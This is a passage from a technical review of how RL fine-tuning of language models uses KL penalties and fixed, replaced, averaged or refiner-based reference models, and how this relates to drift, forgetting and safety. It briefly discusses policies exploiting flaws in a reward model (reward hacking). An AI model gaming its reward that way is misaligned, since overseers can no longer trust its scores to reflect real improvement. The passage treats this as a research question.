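The recipe is ambiguous about which model becomes the reference. One passage specifies the current policy, and another specifies the best checkpoint so far. These are the same while scores are rising, but not after a decline. Copying the current policy would then remove the KL penalty for the behaviour that caused the decline, whereas copying the best checkpoint would pull the policy back toward that checkpoint.

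In NVIDIA's comparison, the new model outperforms both the base model and a 2,000-step predecessor. But there is no matching run without the reference replacement, so the comparison can't separate the effect of replacing the reference from the effects of longer training or the other changes.

#### Whether long training adds new abilities

NVIDIA also reports that, when allowed several attempts, the model solved more problems than the base model, including some that the base model had always failed. DeepSeek, by contrast, had found in *DeepSeekMath* that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer correct more often but did not increase the share of problems it could solve at least once in K attempts.

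The two results can both be right, since ProRL v2 trained for longer and on more kinds of task. The starting model may also be able to solve a problem that it repeatedly fails. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will fail 128 times in a row about 99 percent of the time. Training can make such a rare solution common by reweighting responses that the starting model could already produce. Solving more problems is useful whether or not the starting model could already produce the solutions, but it isn't evidence that replacing the reference overcame the limits of the exponential tilt.

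### Removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) argues for dropping the reference, based on the same observation that led DeepSeek to replace it, that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point. The researchers, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, conclude that a penalty for moving away is unnecessary, and their algorithm, also called DAPO, omits it.

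Clipping remains, but it doesn't limit total drift. DAPO's upper limit lets a token's probability rise by up to 28 percent per batch, so a token that starts at 0.01 could reach about 0.12 after ten batches.

DAPO, which removed the KL penalty, reached 50 percent on AIME 2024 starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. DeepSeek's method had reached 47 percent from the same base model with twice as many steps. Reasoning training can therefore produce strong results without a reference model, but this comparison doesn't show that removing the penalty helped, because the recipes also differed in other ways.

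The researchers added their other techniques one at a time, raising the score from 30 percent with ordinary GRPO to 50 percent. Dynamic sampling, which discards questions whose responses are all right or all wrong, came last and gave the largest gain, from 42 to 50 percent. The results table has no row for removing the KL penalty. Some of the techniques may also serve purposes that the penalty served in other recipes. For example, the higher clipping limit kept entropy from collapsing.

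*Scaling Up RL*, a paper from NVIDIA, responds that removing the KL penalty often suits base models, while a model that can already write coherent reasoning benefits from keeping it. This is plausible, because a fine-tuned model has more useful behaviour to lose. However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model and kept a small penalty. Testing the claim would require training both kinds of starting model with and without the penalty.

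### Whether replacement itself has been isolated

The reports discussed here do not isolate how replacing the reference affects reasoning training. DeepSeekMath replaced the reward model along with the reference, and both Kimi k1.5 and "Scaling Up RL" reset the optimizer when they replaced the reference. A clean experiment would start five runs from one checkpoint. Four would cover every combination of keeping or replacing the reference and keeping or resetting the optimizer, and the fifth would drop the KL penalty.

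The closest controlled evidence comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who used a learned reward model and found that replacing the reference model gave higher gold reward than using a smaller fixed β. A reliable answer checker already provides a reward close to the true one, so there may be little room for that kind of gain. If so, replacement would have to help by making training faster or more stable.

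#### A theoretical case for replacement

Huang and colleagues make an argument of this kind that doesn't depend on reward hacking. They define a policy's coverage as the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best response, so lower is better. They then construct a problem in which the starting model has a coverage of at most six, yet ordinary policy-gradient training takes exponentially long to get close to the best reward. Early in training, the average reward rises while the best response becomes extremely rare, and the gradient then almost vanishes.

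A gradient step that raises the average reward can still make the best response less likely. Suppose the best response has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, another has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.9, and 20 responses with zero reward split the remaining 0.2 equally. The average reward is 0.74. An exact gradient step changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That gives 0.052 for the best response and 0.096 for the second. The best response loses probability because its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average change of 0.067. An exponential tilt would instead give the best response the largest proportional increase in probability.

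A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't solve the problem. To finish within ε of the best reward, β has to be roughly as small as ε, and a penalty that weak can't keep the best response from becoming rare. With replacement, β can stay large. Each round then stays near the tilt and makes a small improvement, and the improvements add up. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is at most about

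β log(2C) / ε

where C is the starting model's coverage. With β = 1, C = 6 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 249 rounds. In a toy simulation with exact gradients, replacing the reference every 100 steps avoided the long plateau that appeared with a fixed reference.

In the 249-round example, the guarantee requires each round to end within about six billionths of a nat of its exact optimum. The versions of PPO that Huang and colleagues analyse also require β to be at least about as large as the rewards, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and "Scaling Up RL" used values of 0.001 and 0.0001, respectively, compared with a reward of 1. Standardizing rewards weakens the penalty further. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward's weight.

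The failure also can't occur in the same way when a single prompt has only right and wrong answers, because the average reward is then the probability of a right answer and can't rise while right answers become rarer. The failure requires either graded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, or many prompts trained with the same weights, so that progress on some comes at the expense of others. Huang and colleagues expect the failure to persist in practice, but their proofs treat each response as a single unit, and their complete guarantees for training with gradient steps cover only a simplified model with fixed features.

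Based on their theory, Huang and colleagues recommend solving the optimization problem fairly well between reference replacements, and tuning the penalty, clipping limits, batch size and number of steps together. Many current recipes instead take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, with a weak penalty or none. Replacing the reference often with a tiny β doesn't follow this advice either.

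### Practice by 2026

Developers had not settled on one approach by late 2026. Huang and colleagues list Kimi K2, the successor to Kimi k1.5, among the models whose training updates the reference. They also list some versions of OAPL, a 2026 training algorithm, and of KARL, a 2026 method for training knowledge agents. Olmo, a family of open models, is trained without the KL penalty. Two other reasoning algorithms, A\*-PO and SPO, keep the original reference.

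Training without a reference has also become a common default in research. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long reasoning, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason* (2026) uses DAPO as its standard algorithm, with the same clipping limits and no KL term. Experiments that use this default can't show whether a fixed or moving reference would have improved the results.

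## 2025: How distance from the starting model relates to forgetting

Many reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty or replace the reference every few hundred steps, which should badly damage a model's other abilities if a fixed reference is what preserves them. In 2025, three research groups measured how reinforcement learning affects abilities it isn't training. All three found that it causes far less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and none attributes this mainly to the penalty. They disagree about how well distance from the starting model explains the difference.

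### Little forgetting without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including MMLU, HumanEval and the instruction-following test IFEval.

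Because learning rates and other settings change the trade-off, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best results of each method. Under reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning gained accuracy but lost old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best predictor was the reversed divergence, KL(π_0 ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task, where π_0 is the starting model and π is the trained model. This divergence is large when π gives very low probability to responses that π_0 would produce.

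Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea most thoroughly on an image classifier small enough to train to convergence hundreds of times. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit of the right parity. Forgetting of the clothing task followed the same curve against KL(π_0 ‖ π) for every training method. A quadratic fit explained 96 percent of the variation. The usual KL(π ‖ π_0) explained 93 percent, while measures of change in the weights or internal activations explained at most 58 percent. For the language models, KL(π_0 ‖ π) explained 71 percent, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noisy estimates.

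They also worked out which correct labels for the digits were closest to the starting classifier's own predictions. Supervised training on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. In the classifier, forgetting therefore depended on the distribution that training aimed for, and reinforcement learning gave no additional protection.

### Why a policy's own samples keep it close

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses the policy already produces, while a supervised dataset may consist of responses the policy would almost never write. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler algorithm that samples from the policy and trains only on the correct responses. Both reached high accuracy with small KL divergences from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, an offline preference method, diverged much more for the same accuracy.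 SimPO also learns from incorrect responses, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain why GRPO stayed closer to the starting model.

The theory covers rewards of 0 and 1. Of all policies that always succeed, the closest to the starting model in KL(π ‖ π_0) is the one obtained by keeping only the starting model's correct responses and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Its drift is log(1/p), the minimum from the previous section, where p is the starting model's success rate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training without a penalty converges to this policy. Repeating hard replacement of the reference model indefinitely would lead to the same policy.

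Real training only approximates this, because the proof assumes that each update fits the restricted distribution almost exactly, and an ordinary gradient step does not. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one has 0.6. An exact gradient step raises the logits of the correct responses in proportion to 0.18 and 0.06, so the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other. If the policy ended up writing only that response, its KL divergence from the starting model would be 1.2 nats, while the minimum for a policy that is always correct is 0.9. Even 1.2 nats is far less than the 46 needed to learn to write only a response to which the starting model gave a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

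Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that training a language model toward a nearby distribution is not enough to prevent forgetting. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge, or Countdown, an arithmetic game. One supervised baseline used only correct responses written by the starting model, which are samples from exactly the nearby distribution in the theory. Models trained this way still forgot severely. After training on Countdown, the 1B Llama model lost 25.3 points on other tasks with this baseline but gained 0.6 with GRPO.

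The likely reason is that the baseline trained for two epochs on at most five stored responses per prompt, so training could make those responses far more probable than they needed to be for the model to answer correctly. When Chen and colleagues collected new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch, supervised training caused little or no forgetting. Samples can therefore be somewhat out of date, but they must be refreshed as the policy changes.

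### Removing the penalty

Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except for Llama models trained on instruction following, where reinforcement learning also caused the most forgetting. The 8B Llama model lost 3.4 points on other tasks even with the penalty, compared with 27.8 after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that training on the policy's own samples, not the penalty, accounts for most of the protection against forgetting.

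In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on a longer sequence of seven visual question-answering tasks. Afterwards they also tested it on MMMU and MMLU-Pro, which cover academic subjects, and on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. The scores below for these three tests come from prompts that asked the model to reason before answering.

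| Measure | Before training | Supervised | GRPO, β = 0.01 | GRPO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 74.2 |

Lai and colleagues infer from the first row that the penalty is not the main protection against forgetting. They think the model is protected because GRPO's reward doesn't change it when all the responses to a question score the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward the given answer even when the question is far too hard for it.

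Other results from the experiment are less favourable to dropping the penalty. Without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart several times from the previous task's checkpoint. Each restart in effect reset the policy and discarded harmful drift, so the 59.5 average overstates how well training worked without the penalty. The POPE score also fell by 12.4 points, although it rose by 5.4 when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. The penalty therefore made little difference to performance on the seven tasks, but it seems to have helped keep training stable and preserve at least one general ability. It wasn't always enough to prevent forgetting, since ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro with the same β.

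The penalty had a clearer effect in *Safety Instincts* (2025), which trains models to resist harmful requests using their own confidence as the reward. With β = 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7 percent of the time but lost 5.6 points on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 3.7 on HumanEval. With β = 0.005, it resisted 98.3 percent of the time and had the best general scores in the sweep. The penalty may matter more with a confidence reward because a policy can probably keep increasing that reward long after it has learned to refuse, while a reward for correct answers stops increasing once the answers are correct.

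### How well drift predicts forgetting

The three accounts can be reconciled. Drift can predict forgetting even if the penalty isn't what keeps drift small. Sampling from the policy already prevents much of the drift, so removing a weak penalty changes neither drift nor forgetting very much. But drift has turned out to predict forgetting less precisely than the classifier experiment suggested.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π_0 ‖ π) and forgetting. In their separate results for two small models on three tasks, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six cases. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence showed more forgetting in only two of the six cases.

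Divergences from different tasks are also hard to compare. Training the 1B Llama model on Countdown with GRPO produced a divergence of 70.6 without any loss on other tasks. Supervised training of the 1.5B Qwen model on its own correct answers to knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0, but the model lost 14 points on other tasks. Countdown may require more change, because KL(π_0 ‖ π) also rises when the policy stops making mistakes that the starting model often made.

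Results from 2026 follow the same pattern. *GFT* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning produced the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting on a 1.5B mathematics model, while GRPO produced little of either. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), models trained with evolution strategies, which search by randomly perturbing the weights, drifted several orders of magnitude further than models trained with GRPO. The evolved models lost old abilities as they drifted, but KL divergence was not associated with old-task accuracy among the GRPO checkpoints. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which examines damage to individual attention heads, also finds that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting.

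*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared supervised and distillation methods for teaching models new documents. Its correlations between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, documents and benchmark. Each correlation came from only six runs, and with so few runs, a correlation weaker than about 0.81 in either direction could easily be due to chance. The results therefore neither support nor refute a link between KL divergence and forgetting.

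Drift is therefore much more useful for distinguishing methods whose drift differs by a large factor, such as supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, than for ranking similar ones. Two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their reference will usually drift by similar amounts, so somewhat less drift in one is weak evidence that it has kept more abilities. Direct tests of those abilities are better, such as the HumanEval comparison for Elastic Reset or the translation and reading tests that Lin and colleagues used for weight averaging.

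### Change on prompts outside the training set

The KL penalty and the usual drift measurement both use prompts from the current task. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99 percent of the time, and after training on mathematics it refuses them only half the time. Its divergence on harmful requests is about 1.6 nats, but a measurement on mathematics problems does not include it.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that depends on the old prompts instead. If D is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on responses that the old policy writes to old-task prompts, the change in expected reward on that task is at most

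B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward and H is the maximum response length. The bound is too loose to serve as a practical guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, limiting the loss to 5 percentage points would require a total divergence, H × D, of no more than 0.005 nats. Still, divergence on the new task's prompts doesn't appear in it at all, and can stand in for D only if the two sets of prompts are similar.

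They found much more forgetting than Lai and colleagues did. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. GRPO without a penalty averaged 59.3 percent when they tested each task immediately after training on it, but 48.5 percent at the end of the sequence. With a penalty on the current task's prompts, the averages were 58.7 and 52.2 percent. The penalty reduced the loss from about 11 points to 6.5 in this model, although Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes.

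They chose recent tasks on which the model initially did poorly, and suggest that earlier studies used datasets old enough that the model may have seen them in pretraining. Distance may matter too, because in a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new behaviour was far enough from anything the policy already produced.

Luo and colleagues' method penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It learned the tasks about as well as GSPO, a variant of GRPO, scoring 69.7 percent to GSPO's 70.1, but it finished at 67.3 percent, compared with 55.9 for GSPO. Its KL divergence on old tasks was also much lower than GSPO's.

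Applying a KL penalty to prompts that require old abilities can also protect those abilities directly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that constraining the KL divergence on replayed pretraining data prevents forgetting better than training on the same data with next-token prediction. The original data isn't always necessary, because a language model can generate text that approximates it.

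The choice of reference model also matters for forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, supervised fine-tuning mostly damaged instruction following, mathematics and programming, the skills that post-training had improved most. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.6 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, as a base model and 85.3 after post-training. A penalty toward the base model could not preserve instruction following on any prompts, because the base model barely has that skill.

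### Safety after reasoning training

Refusing harmful requests is a typical behaviour that a mathematics reward neither tests nor reinforces. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their starting models on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

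The average for reinforcement learning includes both decreases and increases in harmful responses. On the largest set of prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful responses 62.6 percent of the time before training and 38.0 percent after one of the reinforcement learning runs. The rate for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest starting model, rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent after reinforcement learning. This was a much smaller increase than in two supervised models built on the same 32B model, which reached 27.5 and 50.3 percent.

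Cho and colleagues explain the result with the exponential tilt. If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference, reweighting responses by success does not change the safety rate. This argument applies only to prompts that the objective covers. They trained on mathematics, so the tilt does not constrain how the policy answers a harmful request. All their runs also kept a small KL penalty, with β = 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, and they had no matching run without one.

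Chen and colleagues' test with β = 0 comes closest to that missing comparison, because two of the tasks they average to measure forgetting are safety tasks. Removing the penalty made little difference in most settings, but an average over several tasks could hide a change in safety alone.

Large drift seems to be a useful warning sign that a model has become less safe. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on school mathematics with settings from mild to aggressive. Both safety and helpfulness declined as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though less in larger models. Helpfulness dropped consistently once the divergence reached about 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 200-token response.

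### What a moving reference gives up

For a short run on one task with a reliable answer checker, moving the reference may do little harm. Sampling from the policy already favours nearby solutions, and in the ideal case drift stops at log(1/p) nats no matter how often the reference changes.

That limit applies only to what the reward measures, and only within a single task. On each new task, training favors a solution near the policy the last task produced, so small changes can add up across tasks. A fixed reference, unlike a moving one, would counteract this accumulation on the training prompts.

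Choosing a good checkpoint as the new reference doesn't guarantee stability either. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training from the best policy before a run began to deteriorate, and used that policy as the reference. Even with β = 0.1, training improved briefly and then became unstable. *ARMOR* attributes the instability to the direction of the KL penalty, which allows a policy to collapse onto a few shortcuts as long as the reference sometimes produces them.

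Developers who move the reference therefore need to keep a copy of the starting model and measure drift from it on unrelated prompts as well as on the training prompts.

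## 2026: Averaged and adaptive references for reasoning and search agents

WARP and J-BOND used averaged references to train chat models on learned rewards. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba used them for mathematics problems and for agents that answer questions with a search engine, where rewards are more reliable and responses are long. They also worked out how the policy and its running average affect each other, which helps explain what an averaged reference restrains. Other 2026 work adapts the reference differently, for example by having a frozen model correct the policy's responses.

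### How the policy and its average move together

Let θ be the policy's weights, θ̄ the averaged reference's weights, and δ = θ − θ̄ the gap between them. While the gap is small, the KL divergence along a single direction in weight space is roughly ½λδ², where the curvature λ measures how strongly a small change in that direction alters the policy's outputs. (The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix.) The gradient of the penalty is then βλδ, where β is the penalty strength.

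With step size α and reward gradient g, each update is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + α(g − βλδ_t)

θ̄_(t+1) = η θ̄_t + (1 − η) θ_t

where η is the decay, so 1 − η is the averaging rate. Moving the average toward the policy shrinks the old gap to ηδ_t, and the policy's own step then adds to it:

δ_(t+1) = (η − αβλ) δ_t + αg

Each update therefore multiplies any disturbance in the gap by η − αβλ. The disturbance dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. Since η is below 1 and αβλ can't be negative, only the lower limit matters, and it gives the stability condition

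αβλ_max < 1 + η

where λ_max is the largest curvature in any direction.

With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 1.5, the factor is −0.51, so the gap overshoots in alternating directions but settles within a few updates. With αβλ = 2.1, the factor is −1.11, and the oscillation grows by 11 percent per update. Zhang and Ba show that the gap settles without oscillating when αβλ_max is at most η.

A slow average hardly changes the risk of instability. The limit on αβλ_max is 2 for a fixed reference and 1.99 for an average with η = 0.99. With either kind of reference, training becomes unstable when the step size or penalty is too large for the steepest direction.

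### Limiting speed instead of distance

If the reward gradient g stays constant, the gap settles at αg / (1 − η + αβλ). From then on, the average moves as fast as the policy, and each update moves both by

αg(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

An averaged reference therefore limits the policy's speed. With a fixed reference, η = 1 and the speed falls to zero, so the policy stops a distance g/(βλ) from the starting model.

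For example, setting η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01 halves the policy's speed. The table shows how far the policy has moved from the starting model, in units of one unpenalized update.

| Updates | No penalty | Averaged reference | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 72 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 525 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,025 | 100 |

For the first hundred updates, the two references restrain the policy almost equally. After a thousand updates, the policy with the averaged reference is 525 units from the starting model but only 50 from its reference. KL divergence grows with the square of distance here, so the policy's divergence from its reference is less than 1 percent of its divergence from the starting model. The divergence from the reference also stops rising, while the divergence from the starting model continues to grow.

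An averaged reference slows the policy more in some directions than in others. Where αβλ = 1, the policy moves at about 1 percent of its unpenalized speed, and where αβλ = 0.0001, it moves at 99 percent. Averaging thus mostly slows changes that strongly affect the outputs, but it doesn't stop them if the reward consistently favors them. It should therefore delay reward hacking caused by a persistent flaw in the reward, but not prevent it.

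These results assume that the gradient and curvature stay nearly constant and that the policy stays close enough to its average for the quadratic approximation to hold. In practice, the gradient usually shrinks as reward increases. The experiments also used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient, so αβλ can't be calculated directly from the reported learning rate and β.

Even without these assumptions, if the policy and its average start from the same weights, the gap between them is exactly the sum of the policy's past steps, with a step from k updates ago multiplied by η^k. So if no update moves the weights by more than m, the gap can never exceed m/(1 − η), or 100m at η = 0.99. *LoopRPT* (2026) uses nearly the same sum for an averaged teacher in a different kind of training, where the teacher's slow movement keeps the training target from shifting too quickly.

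#### The average used in the experiments

Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99, but they update the average only once every ten training steps. Its memory is therefore about 1,000 steps, ten times as long as in WARP. The starting weights still make up 61 percent of the average after 500 steps, 37 percent after 1,000 and 13 percent after 2,000.

Updating every ten steps also lowers the effective averaging rate in the example to about 0.001 per step, so with αβλ = 0.01 the policy would move at 9 percent of its unpenalized speed instead of 50 percent. After a few hundred steps, most of the reference would still be the starting model, so an improvement over a fixed reference in a run of that length wouldn't show that the starting model can safely be averaged out of the reference.

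### Token-level penalties and the Top-k estimator

WARP used a sequence-level penalty, but Zhang and Ba prefer a token-level one for long responses with reliable rewards. One likely reason is that a token-level penalty avoids noise from later tokens. If the log-ratios between policy and reference vary independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, then under a sequence-level penalty, the sum that multiplies the first token's gradient in a 1,000-token response has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Most of the signal for that token would then come from random variation in the tokens after it.

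Zhang and Ba also changed how they estimate the divergence at each token. The standard GRPO estimator uses only the token the policy sampled. Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary would be exact, but it requires storing probabilities for 130,000 tokens or more at every position. Their Top-k estimator computes the exact contribution of the k most likely tokens, usually 32, and samples one more token to estimate the rest.

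They tested Top-k versions of both reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which the usual objective uses, and forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Tang and Munos showed that GRPO's estimator already has the gradient of forward KL on average, so replacing it with Top-k forward KL keeps the same average gradient and makes each estimate more precise.

The difference matters most for tokens that are becoming less likely under the policy. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10 percent and the policy gives it 0.1 percent, the sampled estimator includes that token about once in 1,000 samples, and then applies a correction about 100 times the usual size. The Top-k estimator includes the token every time.

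Forward KL also protects rare responses at the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.001, the optimal policy keeps every response at about a thousandth of its reference probability or more. The optimal policy under reverse KL, an exponential tilt of the reference, can reduce a wrong response's probability relative to a correct one's by a factor of e^1000.

### Mathematics results

Zhang and Ba trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 40,000 math problems. *Scaling Up RL* started from the same model. Both methods in the table use GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on one attempt.

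| Test | Before training | GRPO | EMA Policy Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Average | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The new method scored higher on all six tests, by 2.5 points on average. It also solved more problems when allowed 16 attempts, so the improvement didn't come from concentrating on fewer kinds of solution.

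The table does not show how much of this improvement comes from the averaged reference, because no row separates its effect from that of the Top-k estimator. The paper's summary attributes the improvement to both, while its discussion of the same figures mentions only the average. The table also has no error margins, and the gain on AIME 2024 is between one and two of 30 problems.

Zhang and Ba found that they needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) to prevent collapse when they trained all the model's weights. DAPO and many recipes that follow it train without a penalty, so this finding may depend on the model and other settings, but it suggests that the averaged reference helped even with such a weak penalty.

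### Search-agent results

The search experiment does separate the two changes. Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5 3B, a base model, to reason, send queries to a search engine and use the results to answer questions. The reinforcement learning loss covered only the text the model wrote, not the retrieved documents. They trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on these two datasets and five others. Four of the seven datasets have questions that require combining several facts.

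| Method | Three general datasets | Four multi-step datasets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.6 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| WARP | 14.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| PPO | 47.6 | 17.4 | 30.3 |
| GRPO | 47.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |
| GRPO with averaged reference | 51.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 |
| + Top-k reverse KL | 52.5 | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| + Top-k reverse KL and entropy term | 52.9 | 34.7 | 42.5 |
| + Top-k forward KL | 52.8 | 34.5 | 42.3 |

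The averaged reference raised the overall score by 3.6 points, and adding the Top-k forward KL estimator raised it by another 7.5. The averaged reference accounts for 4.0 of the 5.6 points gained on general questions, but only 3.4 of the 15.4 gained on multi-step questions.

Much of the larger gain probably comes from keeping the policy's outputs varied. Top-k reverse KL did only slightly better than GRPO's estimator until Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the rest. Forward KL matched that improved result without the term, and it kept outputs more varied for most of training. Variety could help because an agent that settles early on one way of searching may never discover how to combine several searches.

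The forward KL run also used half the learning rate of the others, so two things changed in the step that gained 7.5 points. The gain doesn't require a lower learning rate, because reverse KL with the extra term scored just as well at the original rate.

The table doesn't show what the estimator would add to a fixed reference, because the estimator was added only after the averaged reference was in place. In a separate sweep with k = 32, η = 0.99 did better than the other decays tested and better than a fixed reference, with both forward KL and the entropy-regularized reverse KL. This is the best evidence in the paper that averaging the reference still helps once the KL estimate is precise.

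#### What the WARP comparison can show

WARP scored 10.6, less than 5 points above the untrained model. Zhang and Ba attribute its poor result to the sequence-level penalty, because their own version with a token-level penalty also uses an averaged reference and scored 34.8.

The comparison shows that an averaged reference isn't enough to make a recipe work on this task. WARP and GRPO also use different policy-gradient methods, so the difference can't be attributed to the KL level alone. If the baseline also included WARP's final interpolation toward the initial weights, that step would have pulled the policy back toward a model that scored 5.9.

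PPO's result also makes the explanation less certain. PPO for language models usually applies a sequence-level penalty, yet it scored 30.3 here, close to GRPO's score. A direct test would keep GRPO, the averaged reference and β fixed, and change only whether the gradient is sequence-level or token-level.

#### Drift and other abilities

Zhang and Ba do not report how far the policies drifted from the starting model in either experiment. Their results show that an averaged reference can improve performance on the trained task, but not whether it gives more reward for the same amount of drift, because the better policies may have moved further. They tested only mathematics and question answering, so the results don't show whether the models kept abilities that training didn't reward.

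### An online refiner

An averaged reference restrains every change to the policy, including useful ones. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) propose constraining the policy only on responses that need correction, in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*. Their reference is still the frozen starting model, but it receives the policy's response as part of its prompt.

After the policy answers a question, the reference model uses the question and answer to write a refined version. Its instructions are to copy a correct answer exactly and otherwise make only small repairs. For programming problems, the prompt also includes the reward, which indicates whether the program failed to compile, crashed or passed some of the tests. If the refined version earns a higher reward than the original, training adds a penalty that falls as the policy makes the refined version more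 probable. Otherwise, a filter discards the refined version.

In one example, the policy's program had an indexing error and earned a reward of −0.3. The refiner changed the faulty condition, and the new program earned the full reward of 1. The policy already gave high probability to the tokens preceding the repair, so the penalty came mainly from the repair and the text after it.

This target can follow the policy far from the starting model even though the refiner's weights never change. It also supplies better responses that the policy hadn't sampled, which a KL penalty can't do, so the method resembles supervised training on a constantly updated set of corrections. Any gain may come from the corrections as much as from the looser constraint.

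#### Training dynamics

Ma and colleagues first compared the refiner against a fixed KL penalty and against no constraint, using PPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. One set of runs used 179,000 dialogue prompts and a learned reward model. The other used 5,000 programming problems from APPS, with rewards based on compiling and testing each program.

The pattern was the same on both tasks. With the fixed penalty, reward and drift levelled off. Without a constraint, reward rose, then dropped suddenly as drift spiked. With the refiner, reward and drift both kept rising, and the policy continued to give the refined responses high probability.

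Ma and colleagues tested a fixed reference under difficult conditions. They raised the learning rate until PPO with the default KL penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty to restore a balance between stability and performance. They applied the same settings to the refiner. The fixed penalty was therefore tuned, but at a learning rate chosen because it destabilized training. They did not test an averaged or periodically replaced reference, either of which would have loosened the fixed constraint with little extra effort.

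Another weakness of the dialogue result is that the filter accepts a correction only if the reward model scores it higher than the original. When the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, a correction that removes the exploit will usually score lower, so the filter will discard it. The refiner therefore offers little protection against high-scoring nonsense, although it can stop the policy from producing nonsense that scores badly. Without a separate gold reward, the rising dialogue curve doesn't show that the responses improved.

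#### Programming benchmarks

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on APPS using DAPO, with and without the refiner, and measured the share of programming problems outside the training set that each version solved on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 18.0 | 20.7 |
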